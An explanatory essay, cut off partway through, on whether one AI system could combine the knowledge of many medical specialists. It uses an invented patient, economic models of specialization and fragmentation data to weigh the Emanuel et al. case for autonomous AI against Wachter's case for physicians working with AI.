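# Whether One AI System Could Combine the Skills of Many Clinicians, and What That Would Mean for Physicians

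## What a physician's job combines and why medicine divides it among specialists

A physician finds out what is wrong with a patient, decides what to do about it, and gets it done. Few physicians today do this for the whole of medicine. Cardiologists treat hearts and nephrologists treat kidneys, while a primary care physician, the generalist most patients see first, tries to coordinate the care. Artificial intelligence (AI) could allow one system to hold the knowledge of all these physicians. Physicians, economists and AI researchers disagree about what would follow. Some expect AI alone to give better care than physicians do. Others expect the best care to come from physicians who use AI. Still others think the outcome depends on how much it costs to split the physician's job into parts and hand only some of them to a machine.

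The case of an invented patient, Mrs. Doyle, shows most of what a physician's job involves. She is 68 and has had diabetes for fifteen years, and her kidneys work at a little less than half their normal capacity. For three weeks she has been short of breath on the stairs.

### The work in one case

Mrs. Doyle's primary care physician starts with questions. Mrs. Doyle says she now sleeps propped up on three pillows, which suggests fluid in her lungs. She doesn't think of the ibuprofen she buys for her knee as medicine, so she mentions it only when the physician asks a second time. This matters because ibuprofen makes the body hold on to salt and water and can damage weak kidneys. Her use of it is not in her electronic health record, the software that holds her notes, results and orders. Physicians call this questioning "eliciting the history."

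The physical examination comes next, and someone has to be in the room to do it. The physician listens to her lungs, looks at the veins in her neck and presses a thumb into her shin to see whether the dent stays.

The physician uses the history and the examination to form a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain her problem. Heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly or fills too stiffly to keep up, is at the top. The lower-ranked possibilities are fluid that her kidneys have failed to clear, the anemia that kidney disease often causes, a blood clot in the lung, and narrowed heart arteries, which can cause breathlessness without chest pain in people with diabetes. Tests will reorder the list, but they carry risks. The usual scan for a clot, for example, requires a contrast dye that physicians hesitate to give to someone with her kidney disease.

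Suppose an ultrasound of the heart confirms that she has heart failure. Choosing her treatment now involves three specialties. A diuretic will clear the fluid from her lungs, but too much will worsen her kidney function. An SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug first sold for diabetes, also helps in heart failure and slows kidney disease. It suits her unusually well, provided that her kidney function is high enough and somebody adjusts her other diabetes drugs. She also has to stop taking ibuprofen, which will leave her with knee pain.

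Questioning, reasoning and deciding of this kind are cognitive medical tasks, as opposed to physically examining or operating on the patient. They make up a large part of what physicians bill for. MedPAC's *A Data Book* (2026) is a yearly set of statistics from the commission that advises the US Congress on Medicare, the public insurance for people aged 65 and over. It reports that "evaluation and management", meaning visits in which a clinician assesses a patient and decides on care, made up 52.1% of the $93.8 billion in charges that Medicare allowed under its physician fee schedule in 2024. Imaging made up another 10.7%, and major procedures only 6.7%. The 52.1% is at best a rough guide to the cognitive share of physicians' work, because it measures charges rather than hours and because evaluation visits also include physical examination.

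Mrs. Doyle also has to understand what is happening to her. She thinks "heart failure" means her heart is about to stop. The physician explains that it doesn't, tells her to weigh herself every morning, and says how much weight gain should make her call. Mrs. Doyle also has to trust the advice. Her sister had a bad time with a new diabetes drug, and she is inclined not to take this one. If anything persuades her, it is that this same physician told her the truth about her kidneys six years ago. In *What Makes a Good Physician?*, Kao (2025) writes that patients expect comfort and compassion from a physician as well as skill and judgment. Kao accepts that some patients find a chatbot's answers more empathetic than a clinician's, but distinguishes a persuasive moment of empathy from a relationship that a patient begins and keeps up over time.

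Much of the remaining work is administrative. Somebody must book the ultrasound, refer her to a cardiologist, order a blood test for a week or two after the new drug starts, and make sure the result reaches a person who will act on it. Her drug plan's insurer requires prior authorization, meaning it must approve the drug before it will pay. The form requires a diagnosis code, a test result and a list of cheaper drugs she has already tried. The insurer refuses the first request because the ultrasound report is missing, so a nurse finds the report and resubmits everything. This is institutional navigation, the work of getting care to happen through records, orders, referrals, scheduling, insurers and colleagues. It requires little medical brilliance, but she can't get the drug without it.

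Finally, someone is responsible for the result. If the patient's kidney function drops in the second week, a particular person has to notice, change the dose and explain to her what went wrong, and a licensing board or court knows whom to question. Kao wants any AI in health care to remain under human oversight, with people accountable for its use, partly because developers often cannot fully explain how their tools produce an output.

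### Why nobody knows all of it

Mrs. Doyle's physician could do most of this alone, and a century and a half ago would have had to. Today the physician will probably send her to a cardiologist, and she may already have a nephrologist and an endocrinologist (the specialist for diabetes). According to MedPAC, 133,000 primary care physicians and 491,000 physicians in other specialties billed Medicare in 2024, so nearly four in five were specialists. In the nineteenth century the share was probably no more than 15%, according to an estimate in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy, 1994), a work of economic theory first published in 1992.

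The obvious cause of specialization is that there is more to know. The economist Benjamin Jones (2009) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* that as knowledge accumulates, each generation of inventors has more to learn before it reaches the frontier. Inventors can study for longer or learn a narrower field, but either way each can do less alone and depends more on a team. Physicians treating patients are not usually trying to advance the frontier, but the same constraint applies to them. A cardiologist's training already runs well past the age of thirty, and adding full training in nephrology would take up a good part of a career.

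If narrowing were free, medicine would go on narrowing without limit. Becker and Murphy explain why it stops. In their model a good requires a great many tasks, and a team of $n$ workers divides them equally, so that each worker covers a share $1/n$. The workers start out identical. A worker who covers fewer tasks gets better at them, for the reasons that a full-time surgeon is better than a doctor who operates now and then: operating hones the skill, and it pays a surgeon to study surgery. But a bigger team is harder to run. Messages go astray, and members shirk or hold one another up. Output per worker is therefore a benefit minus a cost,

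$$y = B(H,n) - C(n),$$

where $H$ is the stock of general knowledge. Specialization grows until the gain from one more division just equals the added cost of coordination. With the particular functions that they use to study growth, $y = AH^{\gamma}n^{\theta} - \lambda n^{\beta}$, the best team size comes out as

$$n^{*} = \left(\frac{\theta A H^{\gamma}}{\beta\lambda}\right)^{1/(\beta-\theta)}.$$

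Here $A$ is the level of technology, $\gamma$ measures how much general knowledge adds to output, $\theta$ measures how much a worker gains by specializing, $\lambda$ is the level of coordination costs, and $\beta$, which is larger than $\theta$, determines how fast those costs rise as the team grows. The number of specialists increases with general knowledge and decreases as coordination costs rise.

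Their own medical example is the pediatrician. Most pediatricians don't specialize in a single childhood disease, although they would know more about it if they did. Parents often don't know what is wrong with their child, and if every pediatrician specialized that narrowly, they would have to take the child to several to find out. Some pediatricians do specialize in diseases that demand a lot of knowledge, such as childhood cancers and liver disease. Mrs. Doyle has the same problem as those parents, because the specialist she needs for her symptom depends on a diagnosis she doesn't have yet.

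In the model, if specializing brought no gain, so that $B$ did not depend on $n$, the most efficient team would have one member. Becker and Murphy give this case one sentence, which is reasonable for human workers. It deserves more attention now because a machine trained on the textbooks of every specialty might come much closer to it, at least for the part of the work that consists of knowing things. Much of the interest in medical AI comes from that possibility, even where nobody describes it in these terms.

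### What the division costs

Each division of the work creates a handover, and handovers lose information. Mrs. Doyle's cardiologist may raise her diuretic dose without knowing that her nephrologist lowered it in March, and perhaps neither doctor will ever hear about the ibuprofen.

The physician Matthew Press published a count of the work it took to prevent this in one case, which Costs of Care's *Care Coordination from the View of a Primary Care Physician* quotes. The patient was a 70-year-old man with a tumor of the bile duct. In the 80 days between the scan result and the operation, 11 clinicians besides Press treated him. He had 5 procedures and 11 office appointments, none of them with Press. Press communicated with the other clinicians 40 times and with the patient or his wife 12 times. *Causes and Consequences of Fragmented Care Delivery* (Agha, Frandsen and Rebitzer, 2017) recounts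 that, despite this coordination, a cardiologist's decision upset the patient's electrolytes (the salts in his blood), and correcting the problem took more calls, more laboratory tests and a change of medication.

Ordinary older patients see many clinicians too. The median person on Medicare sees 8 different providers a year, and one in ten sees more than 21, according to Agha and colleagues. MedPAC counted 24.3 encounters per person in traditional Medicare in 2024, up from 22.3 in 2019. (An encounter here is one clinician's bill on one claim, so a radiologist who reads a scan without meeting the patient counts.) Specialists accounted for 13.1 of the 2024 encounters and primary care physicians for 3.2, down from 3.5 in 2019. The rest were with nurse practitioners, physician assistants, therapists and others. Primary care has also become more scattered. HealthDay's *2017 to 2023 saw decrease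 in primary care visit rates* reports that a measure of continuity in older adults' primary care fell from 0.72 to 0.65 between 2019 and 2023.

In simple comparisons, patients whose care is more fragmented cost more to treat and get worse care. *Care fragmentation, quality, and costs among chronically ill patients* sorts patients by how fragmented their primary care physician's style of care is. Spending was $10,396 per patient in the most fragmented quarter and $5,854 in the least fragmented. Departures from best practice were also more common in the most fragmented quarter (32.8% against 25.9%), as were preventable hospitalizations (9.1% against 7.1%). But sicker people need more specialists and also cost more, so some of the gap probably reflects illness.

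Agha and colleagues got around much of this problem by following Medicare patients who moved from one region to another, since patients bring their diseases with them. After a move, the fragmentation of a patient's care shifted by about 63% of the difference between the old region and the new one, which means that most of the regional variation comes from how local physicians practice. The researchers attribute this to habit. A physician who manages diabetes in the office gets better at managing it, a physician who refers gets better at referring, and two identical patients end up with different care. Moving to a region one standard deviation more fragmented (roughly, the typical distance of a region from the average) raised a patient's use of care by 10%. Hospitalizations also rose when care was split among several primary care physicians.

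*Fragmented division of labor and healthcare costs* (Agha, Frandsen and Rebitzer, 2019), the later version of the same study, finds that patients in regions with more fragmented care get more repeat scans, but also more vaccines and more of the diabetes care that guidelines recommend. The evidence that fragmentation makes care more expensive is fairly strong, and stronger than the evidence that it makes patients sicker. Specialists presumably do some of the good they are trained to do.

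Patients notice the gaps. In *Gaps in the Coordination of Care for Older Adults*, Kern, Aucapina and colleagues (2025) surveyed 94 people in New York who had heart disease or risk factors for it and whose care was spread over many physicians. Nearly half (48%) reported a problem with coordination. About 7% blamed poor coordination for something that had gone wrong in the past year, most often an interaction between drugs from different prescribers. The sample was small and included only people with scattered care, so the figures apply to patients like Mrs. Doyle rather than to everyone her age.

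The natural remedy is to hire someone to coordinate. *Care Coordination and Hospitalization in Older Adults* (Kern, Aucapina and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of this with 400 patients, who had a median of 14 visits to 8 physicians in a year. Half got usual care, in which a care manager steps in after a hospital stay or when a physician asks for one. The other half also got proactive calls from care managers, who offered help to anyone who described a problem. The calls made no difference to emergency visits or hospital stays, but only 9 of the 45 people who described a problem accepted help. The most common reason for refusing was that they were already coordinating their own care. One care manager wrote that the "patient is her own care coordinator," because her specialists in one health system did not talk to her primary care physician in another. The trial therefore provides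 little evidence about whether hiring a coordinator works, but better evidence that patients are doing the coordinating themselves.

### Two meanings of "bundle"

A bundle is a set of tasks or skills that one worker or system supplies together. In arguments about medical AI, people switch between two meanings of the word.

A physician's job can combine many fields of knowledge, such as cardiology, nephrology and endocrinology. It can also combine many kinds of work: taking the history, examining the patient, diagnosing, choosing treatment, explaining it, earning trust, arranging care, getting approval and answering for the result. Mrs. Doyle's cardiologist does nearly all of this work, but in one field. The country doctor of 1850 did all of it in every field, though medicine then had very little to offer in any of them.

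An AI system could match the knowledge of every specialist and still be unable to do most of the other parts of a physician's job. Suppose Mrs. Doyle describes her symptoms from home to a chatbot that is as good as the best cardiologist, nephrologist and endocrinologist combined. (Whether any system is that good would have to be tested.) It asks about painkillers, identifies heart failure as the most likely diagnosis and names the right drug at the right dose. She still has no ultrasound, prescription or insurance approval, nobody has listened to her lungs, and no one is responsible if the plan is wrong. Becker and Murphy's model assumes that output is only as large as the output of the weakest task. That is too strict for medicine as a whole, since good advice has some value by itself, but it fits the drug well, because the correct choice does not relieve her breathlessness if the insurer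 refuses to pay for it.

The distinction also limits how much coordination an AI that combined specialties could eliminate. A system that knew both cardiology and nephrology well would not need to send messages between the two, and might have caught the electrolyte problem in Press's patient before it happened. The patient would still have needed the surgeon and the 5 procedures, and the people doing them would still have needed to be told what the others had found. Nor would more knowledge have helped the New York patient whose two health systems did not communicate with each other. Coordination problems that arise because separate organizations do the work would remain however much the AI knew, unlike those that arise because no one person knows all of medicine.

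Developers are also working on the columns, so far mostly one or two at a time. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025), the report of a meeting convened by the medical journal *JAMA*, sorts AI tools partly by the kind of work they do. Clinical tools help with diagnosis and treatment. Business tools handle tasks such as scheduling, billing and prior authorization requests. Hybrid tools do some of each. For example, AI "scribes" listen to a visit, write the note and the bill, and may also suggest a diagnosis.

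### Language models, agents and who decides

The argument centers on large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. A large language model is a program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, and that developers then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. Because the same model trains on text from cardiology, nephrology and every other field, combining specialties is almost a by-product of how developers build these systems.

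A language model by itself produces text. An agent is an AI system that can also decide on steps and carry them out; Angus and colleagues define agentic AI by its capacity for autonomous decision-making. In a clinic, an agent could open Mrs. Doyle's record, find the missing ultrasound report, attach it to the insurer's form and check the next day for a reply. AI might come to cover more of the columns through agents. They need permission as well as skill, because a hospital has to give the software access to its records and somebody has to authorize it to place orders.

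The remaining distinction is who makes the decision. AI alone means care in which the AI decides and no clinician reviews the individual case, even if physicians wrote the general rules beforehand or check a sample of cases afterwards. Physician with AI, or hybrid care, means that a physician uses or reviews the AI's output and makes the final decision. In Mrs. Doyle's case, the difference is whether a physician looks at her kidney results and drug list before the prescription goes out. The definitions are clear, but the distinction can blur in a busy clinic, where a physician with forty AI-drafted prescriptions to sign before lunch may not read all of them.

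## The view that AI alone will give better care than physicians

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion essay published in *JAMA* in August 2026, argues that physicians who read AI-drafted prescriptions and change the ones that look wrong will soon do more harm than good. Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania who has advised the White House on health policy, wrote it with Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow there; the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla; and his son Neal Khosla, who runs an AI primary care company.

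The main professional bodies take the opposite position. The American Medical Association (AMA) prefers the phrase "augmented intelligence," and the American College of Physicians wants to limit AI to a supportive role. Emanuel and his co-authors disagree, though only about cognitive medical tasks, not surgery.

### From five tasks to a forecast

The essay starts by claiming that AI already rivals or outperforms licensed physicians at five tasks: eliciting medically relevant information, forming a differential diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. For Mrs. Doyle, these would cover everything from asking about painkillers to adjusting her diabetes drugs over the following years, but not examining her, gaining her trust or getting the insurer's approval. The essay therefore makes a broad claim about combining specialties, but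 only a partial one about combining the different kinds of work physicians do.

The evidence for this view is a review of studies published since January 2024, most of which used prepared cases or simulated consultations. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the chronic diseases the review covers are high cholesterol, osteoarthritis, diabetes and breast cancer. Mrs. Doyle has one of these, plus heart failure and kidney disease, and she is hard to treat because she has all three together.

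Emanuel and colleagues expect the gap between AI and physicians to widen. AI is improving fast, and most of the studies they reviewed did not test reasoning models, a kind of language model that developers began releasing in late 2024 and that works through a problem at length before answering. Published comparisons therefore probably overstate how well physicians perform relative to current AI, because developers have since replaced the models tested. Physicians may also get worse through deskilling, the loss of ability at a task after a machine takes over part of it. Researchers have documented this among endoscopists who use AI during colonoscopies. That evidence covers only one specialty and a largely visual skill, so the prediction that AI will improve has much better support than the prediction that physicians will decline.

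The essay goes beyond ordinary enthusiasm about medical AI by arguing that once AI alone is reliably better than physicians alone, a physician who corrects its output will lower its accuracy. Emanuel explained why in an interview with Southwick (*Ezekiel Emanuel*, 2026). If AI is right 99.9% of the time, he said, a doctor who overrules it is more likely to introduce an error than to remove one.

A little algebra shows when this holds. Suppose the AI is right in a share $a$ of cases, and a reviewing physician fixes a share $c$ of its errors but wrongly overrules a share $f$ of its correct answers. The accuracy of the pair is

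$$a(1-f) + (1-a)c,$$

which is higher than $a$ only if

$$\frac{f}{c} < \frac{1-a}{a}.$$

Suppose a physician reviewing an AI's answers catches half of its errors and wrongly changes 1% of its correct answers. If the AI is right 80% of the time, it makes 200 errors in 1,000 cases. The physician removes 100 and adds 8, which reduces the total to 108. If the AI is right 99.9% of the time, it makes only one error in 1,000 cases. The same physician has an even chance of catching that error but adds about ten new ones.

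The conclusion depends on $f$ staying at 1%. A physician who overruled the AI only when she knew something it didn't could get $f$ close to zero, and then her review would help at any level of accuracy. Emanuel and colleagues think real physicians overrule it more often than that. They cite algorithm aversion, people's tendency to distrust and override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate. About 75% of studies on the subject find this tendency, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. They also cite two reviews of experiments that pair people with AI, which on average support the same conclusion. However, the formula counts every error equally, so it can undervalue a physician who makes ten trivial changes but stops one lethal dose, even though her review is probably worth the fee.

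The essay therefore forecasts that superior autonomous AI will likely be ready for cognitive medical tasks in "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030," as quoted in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). This would be true if AI were ready for one narrow workflow, such as adjusting insulin doses, even if no hospital had permission to use it. Physicians' jobs would change if AI were ready for many workflows, which the essay forecasts only as a "maybe." A later opinion article by two of the essay's authors, Emanuel and Baker-Butler, is titled *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030* (2026). That title is firmer about the outcome but still limits it to "some" tasks. *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, which Khosla wrote with others, argues only for a willingness to experiment with AI in control, and accepts that physicians with AI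 may be a perfectly good way to deliver care.

Forecasts of this kind are decades old. In 1970, the physician William Schwartz wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that computers would augment, and in some cases largely replace, the physician's intellectual functions. Vinod Khosla predicted in 2012 that machines would replace 80% of doctors. According to *Will AI Replace Doctors?* (Battelle, 2025), he predicted in 2024 that AI would soon make medical care essentially free.

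### How often physicians err

How good AI has to be depends on how good physicians are now. Emanuel and Baker-Butler make this point in a reply to the physician Robert Wachter, a critic of the essay, who published their reply in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026). They compare hybrid care to letting people drive cars with automatic safety features, which they say kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would. On physicians' current performance, they cite about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year, unsuitable drugs prescribed to 15% to 35% of older people living outside institutions, and the management of high blood pressure.

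*The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care* (Singh, Meyer and Thomas, 2014) is the source of the 12 million figure. It counts missed opportunities to make a correct or timely diagnosis from the evidence available, so the figure includes late diagnoses as well as wrong ones. Nearly all of the estimate is based on charts from primary care visits in two health systems in 2006 and 2007. Among the visits they checked, reviewers found errors in 20.9% of those followed by an unplanned hospital stay within two weeks, 5.4% of those followed by an unscheduled return visit, and 2.1% of those followed by neither. The last group was by far the largest, so it accounts for four-fifths of the estimate, but reviewers found only 13 errors in the 614 charts they checked from it, and each of those errors represents more than 700,000 Americans a year.

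That is a weak basis for a national number, but the number may well be too low. Singh and colleagues think so because charts are incomplete and their method missed uncommon and slow-moving diseases. Twelve million people is about 5% of US adults, and *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* reports that other studies put the share of outpatients affected at 5% to 13%. Singh and colleagues estimate that about half of the errors could have caused serious harm, whether or not they did.

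Counted per visit, the same data give an error rate of about 2.4%. Physicians do far worse on the cases researchers often use to compare them with AI, because researchers choose those cases for their difficulty. Comparing AI with the 12 million figure would require counting its missed diagnoses across ordinary visits in the same way. Emanuel accepts that the data for such a comparison are missing. He told Southwick that physicians' rate of misdiagnosis is high, "but we don't know exactly how high."

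The drug figure is a fair summary of estimates that vary with the definition. It refers to the Beers criteria, the American Geriatrics Society's list of drugs that older people should generally avoid. A federal health target, *Reduce the proportion of older adults who use inappropriate medications*, covers 33 drugs and gives 15.9% for 2015. The Lown Institute's *More than a third of older adults are prescribed potentially inappropriate drugs* reports over 34% for 2011 to 2015, using the 2019 version of the criteria. *Prevalence of Potentially Inappropriate Medication Use in Older Adults*, by Davidoff, Miller and colleagues, covers older people who took prescription drugs between 2006 and 2010. It reports 42.6% under a broad reading of the list and 30.7% after applying the list's exceptions for short courses and particular conditions. Anti-inflammatory painkillers were the most common inappropriate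 drugs. Mrs. Doyle's ibuprofen is one of these painkillers, but it would not have been counted because she buys it without a prescription.

In a federal survey covering 2021 to 2023, only 20.7% of adults with high blood pressure had it below 130/80, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hypertension in the US*. About half (51.2%) were on treatment, so roughly two in five of those treated reached that target. But better treatment decisions can't help people who aren't being treated, and only 59.2% of adults with high blood pressure knew they had it.

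The drug and blood pressure figures are odd evidence for an argument about reasoning. The Beers list has existed since 1991, and physicians know that a pressure of 160 is too high. It is more likely that they run out of time, or that patients want to keep taking their usual sleeping pills or don't come back. An AI system that checked on every patient every week might do much better. That may be the best argument for it, but the advantage would come more from persistent follow-up than from diagnostic skill.

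### Does medicine follow chess?

Emanuel and colleagues expect medicine to go through the same stages as chess. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and an unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005. For some years, teams of a human and a computer still played better than computers alone, but by 2017 computers alone had surpassed even the best of these teams.

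In chess, a human and a program working together both see the whole board, and the rules never change. Once programs could evaluate positions better than any human, the human partner had nothing left to contribute, and when the two disagreed, the human was usually wrong. Chess programs can also play millions of games and get each result immediately, whereas a physician may not learn whether a diagnosis was right until months later, if ever.

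The comparison with chess fits medicine best when the physician and the AI have the same complete set of facts, as in a prepared case. It fits less well when the physician knows something the AI doesn't, as Mrs. Doyle's physician does after feeling her shin and watching her hesitate over the new drug. A reader commenting on a post by the oncologist Vinay Prasad points out that anyone can check whether a chess move is legal, but nobody can easily check whether a medical record is true. The reader had seen a live record that listed a patient as both pregnant and due for prostate cancer screening.

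Emanuel and Baker-Butler would answer that AI can question patients itself, and does so better than physicians. If that holds up with real patients, the physician would know little that the AI doesn't beyond the findings of the physical examination, and the chess comparison would be much stronger.

The history of chess does not support the essay's date of 2030. Computers took twenty years after Deep Blue's victory to surpass teams of humans and computers, while the essay predicts a similar change in medicine about eight years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Accepting the parallel also doesn't require accepting care by AI alone. KevinMD's *The parallel evolution of computer chess and AI in health care* (2025) draws the same comparison but concludes that physicians must remain the final arbiters and sign off on treatment.

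### What the authors concede

The essay itself contains most of the obvious objections to this view. According to Medical Economics, it acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations rather than real clinical encounters. It also acknowledges that physicians matched or beat AI in a few recent studies, including at diagnosing an intermittent heart rhythm disorder (paroxysmal atrial fibrillation) and in cases with atypical features. The essay also acknowledges that language models can still behave unpredictably when testers try to trip them up.

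The reliance on simulations is the most serious of these. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) reviews similar comparisons and concludes that they do not establish safety or effectiveness in real patient care. The cardiologist Eric Topol is himself critical of medicine, which he says tends to minimize its errors (Topol, 2026). But Southwick reports that he responded to the essay by saying the superiority of AI "remains unproven," because the studies were not of real-world medicine. Emanuel agrees that few of them were, and blames the lack of rules on approval, liability and payment, which makes it hard to test AI alone on patients. He is probably right about the cause, but the evidence from real-world care is still missing.

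The authors also accept that surgery, childbirth, colonoscopy and other procedures still need people, since current robots cannot perform them on their own. Emanuel adds that hospitals will need doctors who can work without AI when a power failure or cyberattack disables the computers. This is hard to reconcile with the essay's prediction about deskilling, because a physician who has left diagnosis to AI for years will be out of practice when the computers fail.

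The essay gives less attention to communication and trust, but Prasad makes an argument that would support its case. He suggests that long talks about the end of life take up perhaps 5% of an oncologist's week, and says a nurse with a gift for them could have them instead. The need for a human touch therefore does not, in his view, establish a need for oncologists as they are today. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, rejects this task-by-task approach, writing in a reply to Emanuel that "medicine is not a collection of tasks."

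### Who stands to gain

Three of the four authors have financial ties to companies that could profit if they are right. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, which offers virtual primary care. Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and was an early investor in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm that backs health care companies, according to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*.

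That article criticizes *JAMA* for printing the authors' biographies without warning readers how much their interests might bias the essay. It quotes the publishing commentator Kent Anderson, who called the essay "basically an ad in editorial clothing." It also reports that a press release called the essay a "peer-reviewed study" and that *Forbes* then presented the opinion piece as new research.

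Prasad replies that the vast majority of essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend, such as doctors who consult for a drug's maker or earn money by implanting a device. He would welcome a rebuttal by someone without conflicts if the journal ran one for every conflicted article. "Vast majority" looks too strong, given an audit cited by The Medical Republic of the drug and device editorials that *JAMA* published in 2016 with a US physician as author. Nearly 22% had an author with a financial conflict tied to the product under discussion. But the audit defined conflicts narrowly, and a rate of about one in five is high enough to support his point that this essay is not unusual.

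None of this makes the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check which studies the authors chose and how they interpreted them, especially on review by physicians, where the commercial stake is most direct. Vinod Khosla describes his son's company as one in which doctors supervise AI assistants. If regulators stopped requiring that supervision, the company could save much of what it pays those doctors.

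## The view that physicians working with AI will give the best care

Robert Wachter accepts most of the claims Emanuel and his co-authors make about AI's abilities, but thinks patients will do best with a physician who uses AI. He chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, and wrote *A Giant Leap* (2026), a book on AI in health care. The two sides are on friendly terms. Emanuel says reading the book's manuscript got him thinking about AI in medicine, and Vinod Khosla wrote a blurb for it.

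Wachter answered the *JAMA* essay in an August 2026 post, "On Straw Men and Doormen." He agrees there that AI will often beat physicians at diagnosis and management when given a curated set of facts, and that physicians who intervene may sometimes get in the way. In his introduction to the reply to that post, he also concedes that he expects AI eventually to turn a messy real case into an accurate summary of the problem, which many physicians had assumed only people could do. As for bedside manner, he says in KevinMD's *Gradually, then suddenly* (2026) that AI has no empathy, but "it can fake empathy like the best doctor."

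Wachter disputes that these abilities add up to a physician's job. He thinks Emanuel and colleagues underestimate what physicians do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments, and how likely patients are to keep wanting it. On this view, physicians with AI would be the top tier of care and AI alone would be a cheaper tier, or "economy class" in the airline terms that some people now use. Sandle (2026), in *AI and healthcare*, suggests that the class of care may matter less than whether more people can get good medical expertise at all. That is a fair point about what to offer a patient who has no physician, but it doesn't affect the ranking. Wachter doesn't ignore the price of the top tier either. Walker and Gorenstein (2026), in *‘We Can’t Afford All These Humans’*, describe him as cautiously optimistic that AI will bring a "golden age" of medicine, and their headline shows why cost might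 override the ranking.

Part of the disagreement is about timing. Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite Waymo's driverless cars as evidence for removing the human. Wachter rides in one about once a week and trusts it enough to nap sometimes, but he credits that trust to gradual development. Carmakers started with cruise control and automatic braking, and the cars then drove millions of miles with a person at the wheel watching for mistakes. He fears that if medicine skips those stages, one well-publicized death could set medical AI back five years. This is a good argument for hybrid care as a temporary stage but a poor one for making it permanent, since Waymo eventually removed the person at the wheel.

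### The doorman argument

Wachter's case for keeping physicians permanently rests on an analogy from the advertising executive Rory Sutherland, who coined the term "doorman fallacy" in his 2019 book *Alchemy* (Stuff, 2025). In the analogy, a consultant looking for savings at a hotel asks what the doorman does and is told that he opens the door. An automatic door does that for less money and is never absent, so the hotel installs one and lets the doorman go. The saving appears in the next month's accounts. The hotel later finds out that he also kept an eye on who came in, recognized returning guests and helped people with their bags. Nobody had written these tasks down because the hotel didn't pay for them separately.

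The consultant's mistake was to define the doorman's job as opening the door. Under that definition, it is fair to compare him with an automatic door, and the automatic door does the job better. But improving the door would not restore what the hotel lost. Likewise, a perfect diagnostic score would not refute Wachter's argument, so he can concede a lot about AI's accuracy without weakening it.

Suppose Mrs. Doyle's clinic defines her physician's job as the five cognitive tasks in the *JAMA* essay and gives them to an AI system. The system identifies heart failure and picks the SGLT2 inhibitor at the right dose. Her physician would have chosen the same drug, but she would also have seen Mrs. Doyle hesitate, remembered that Mrs. Doyle's sister had a bad experience, and talked it through with her. Mrs. Doyle has had reason to trust her physician for six years, and without that conversation she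 may never collect the prescription. If she arrived at the emergency department four months later with her lungs full of fluid, probably nobody would connect it to the change in how the clinic works, because her record would show a correct diagnosis and the recommended drug.

Companies have made this mistake. An O'Reilly article describes how the Commonwealth Bank of Australia laid off 45 customer service agents after introducing a voice bot, then reversed the decision when it realized it still needed them. Taco Bell paused a rollout of AI ordering at its drive-throughs after customers complained of errors and confusion. Both companies could undo these changes quickly, but a health system that had stopped training physicians would need more than a decade to replace them. An undetected loss would therefore do far more harm in medicine than in a hotel.

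Two reversals are weak evidence, though, because people are more likely to write about replacements that fail. Elevator operators also did more than press buttons, but few passengers miss them. The analogy is a reason to suspect that the list of tasks is incomplete, but it doesn't show that the missing tasks are worth paying for or that only a physician can do them. In Mrs. Doyle's case, a nurse found the missing ultrasound report, and a nurse who had known her for years might also have persuaded her to take the drug.

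### The reply that doormen don't cause deaths

Emanuel and Baker-Butler deny that AI needs curated facts, and they reject an Oxford study of laypeople using chatbots that Wachter cites on that point. In the reply that Wachter published, they answer the doorman analogy by saying of surplus doormen that "keeping them around doesn't cause deaths," whereas a physician who overrules a more accurate AI might cause them.

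This improves on the analogy. A hotel that keeps its doorman pays only his wage, so any hidden benefit worth more than the wage justifies keeping him. A hospital that keeps physicians in the decision may also harm patients. Physicians' valuable unlisted work therefore justifies keeping them in the decision only if it is worth more than the errors they add.

But the unlisted work can also save lives, and even a little of it may be enough. When the physician in the earlier calculation reviews an AI that is right 99.9% of the time, the share of correct plans falls to just under 99%. If 70% of patients follow a plan that comes from AI alone, she offsets her mistakes when 70.7% follow the plan from her, and any higher share is a gain. This calculation treats every error as equally serious, and she may not be more persuasive than the AI. An AI system that phones Mrs. Doyle every week might get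 more patients to take their pills than a physician who sees them twice a year. Still, the reply rests on the assumption that accuracy decides the matter, and in this example a difference of less than one percentage point in how many patients follow the plan outweighs the difference in accuracy.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite an estimate that physicians make 12 million diagnostic errors a year, but it predates language models and so describes physicians alone. Because Wachter is defending physicians who work with AI, the estimate doesn't settle the matter either.

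The reply also conflates keeping physicians with letting them overrule the AI. A clinic could leave the choice of drug to the AI and keep a physician to examine Mrs. Doyle, listen to her worry about her sister, and report anything the AI had missed. It would lose little accuracy and keep most of the benefits described in the doorman argument. Emanuel and Baker-Butler haven't shown that a physician in that role does any harm, but the doorman analogy doesn't justify giving the physician the final decision, as hybrid care requires.

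### What the professional bodies defend

The AMA and the American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, do want physicians to keep the final decision. In June 2026 the AMA's delegates adopted policies meant to hold AI under physician oversight, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). Two months later the AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) set out five "enduring responsibilities" that are supposed to survive any change in technology:

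- Preserving trust through human connection. Patients will bring questions and chatbot answers to the visit, and the physician helps them interpret these and decide.
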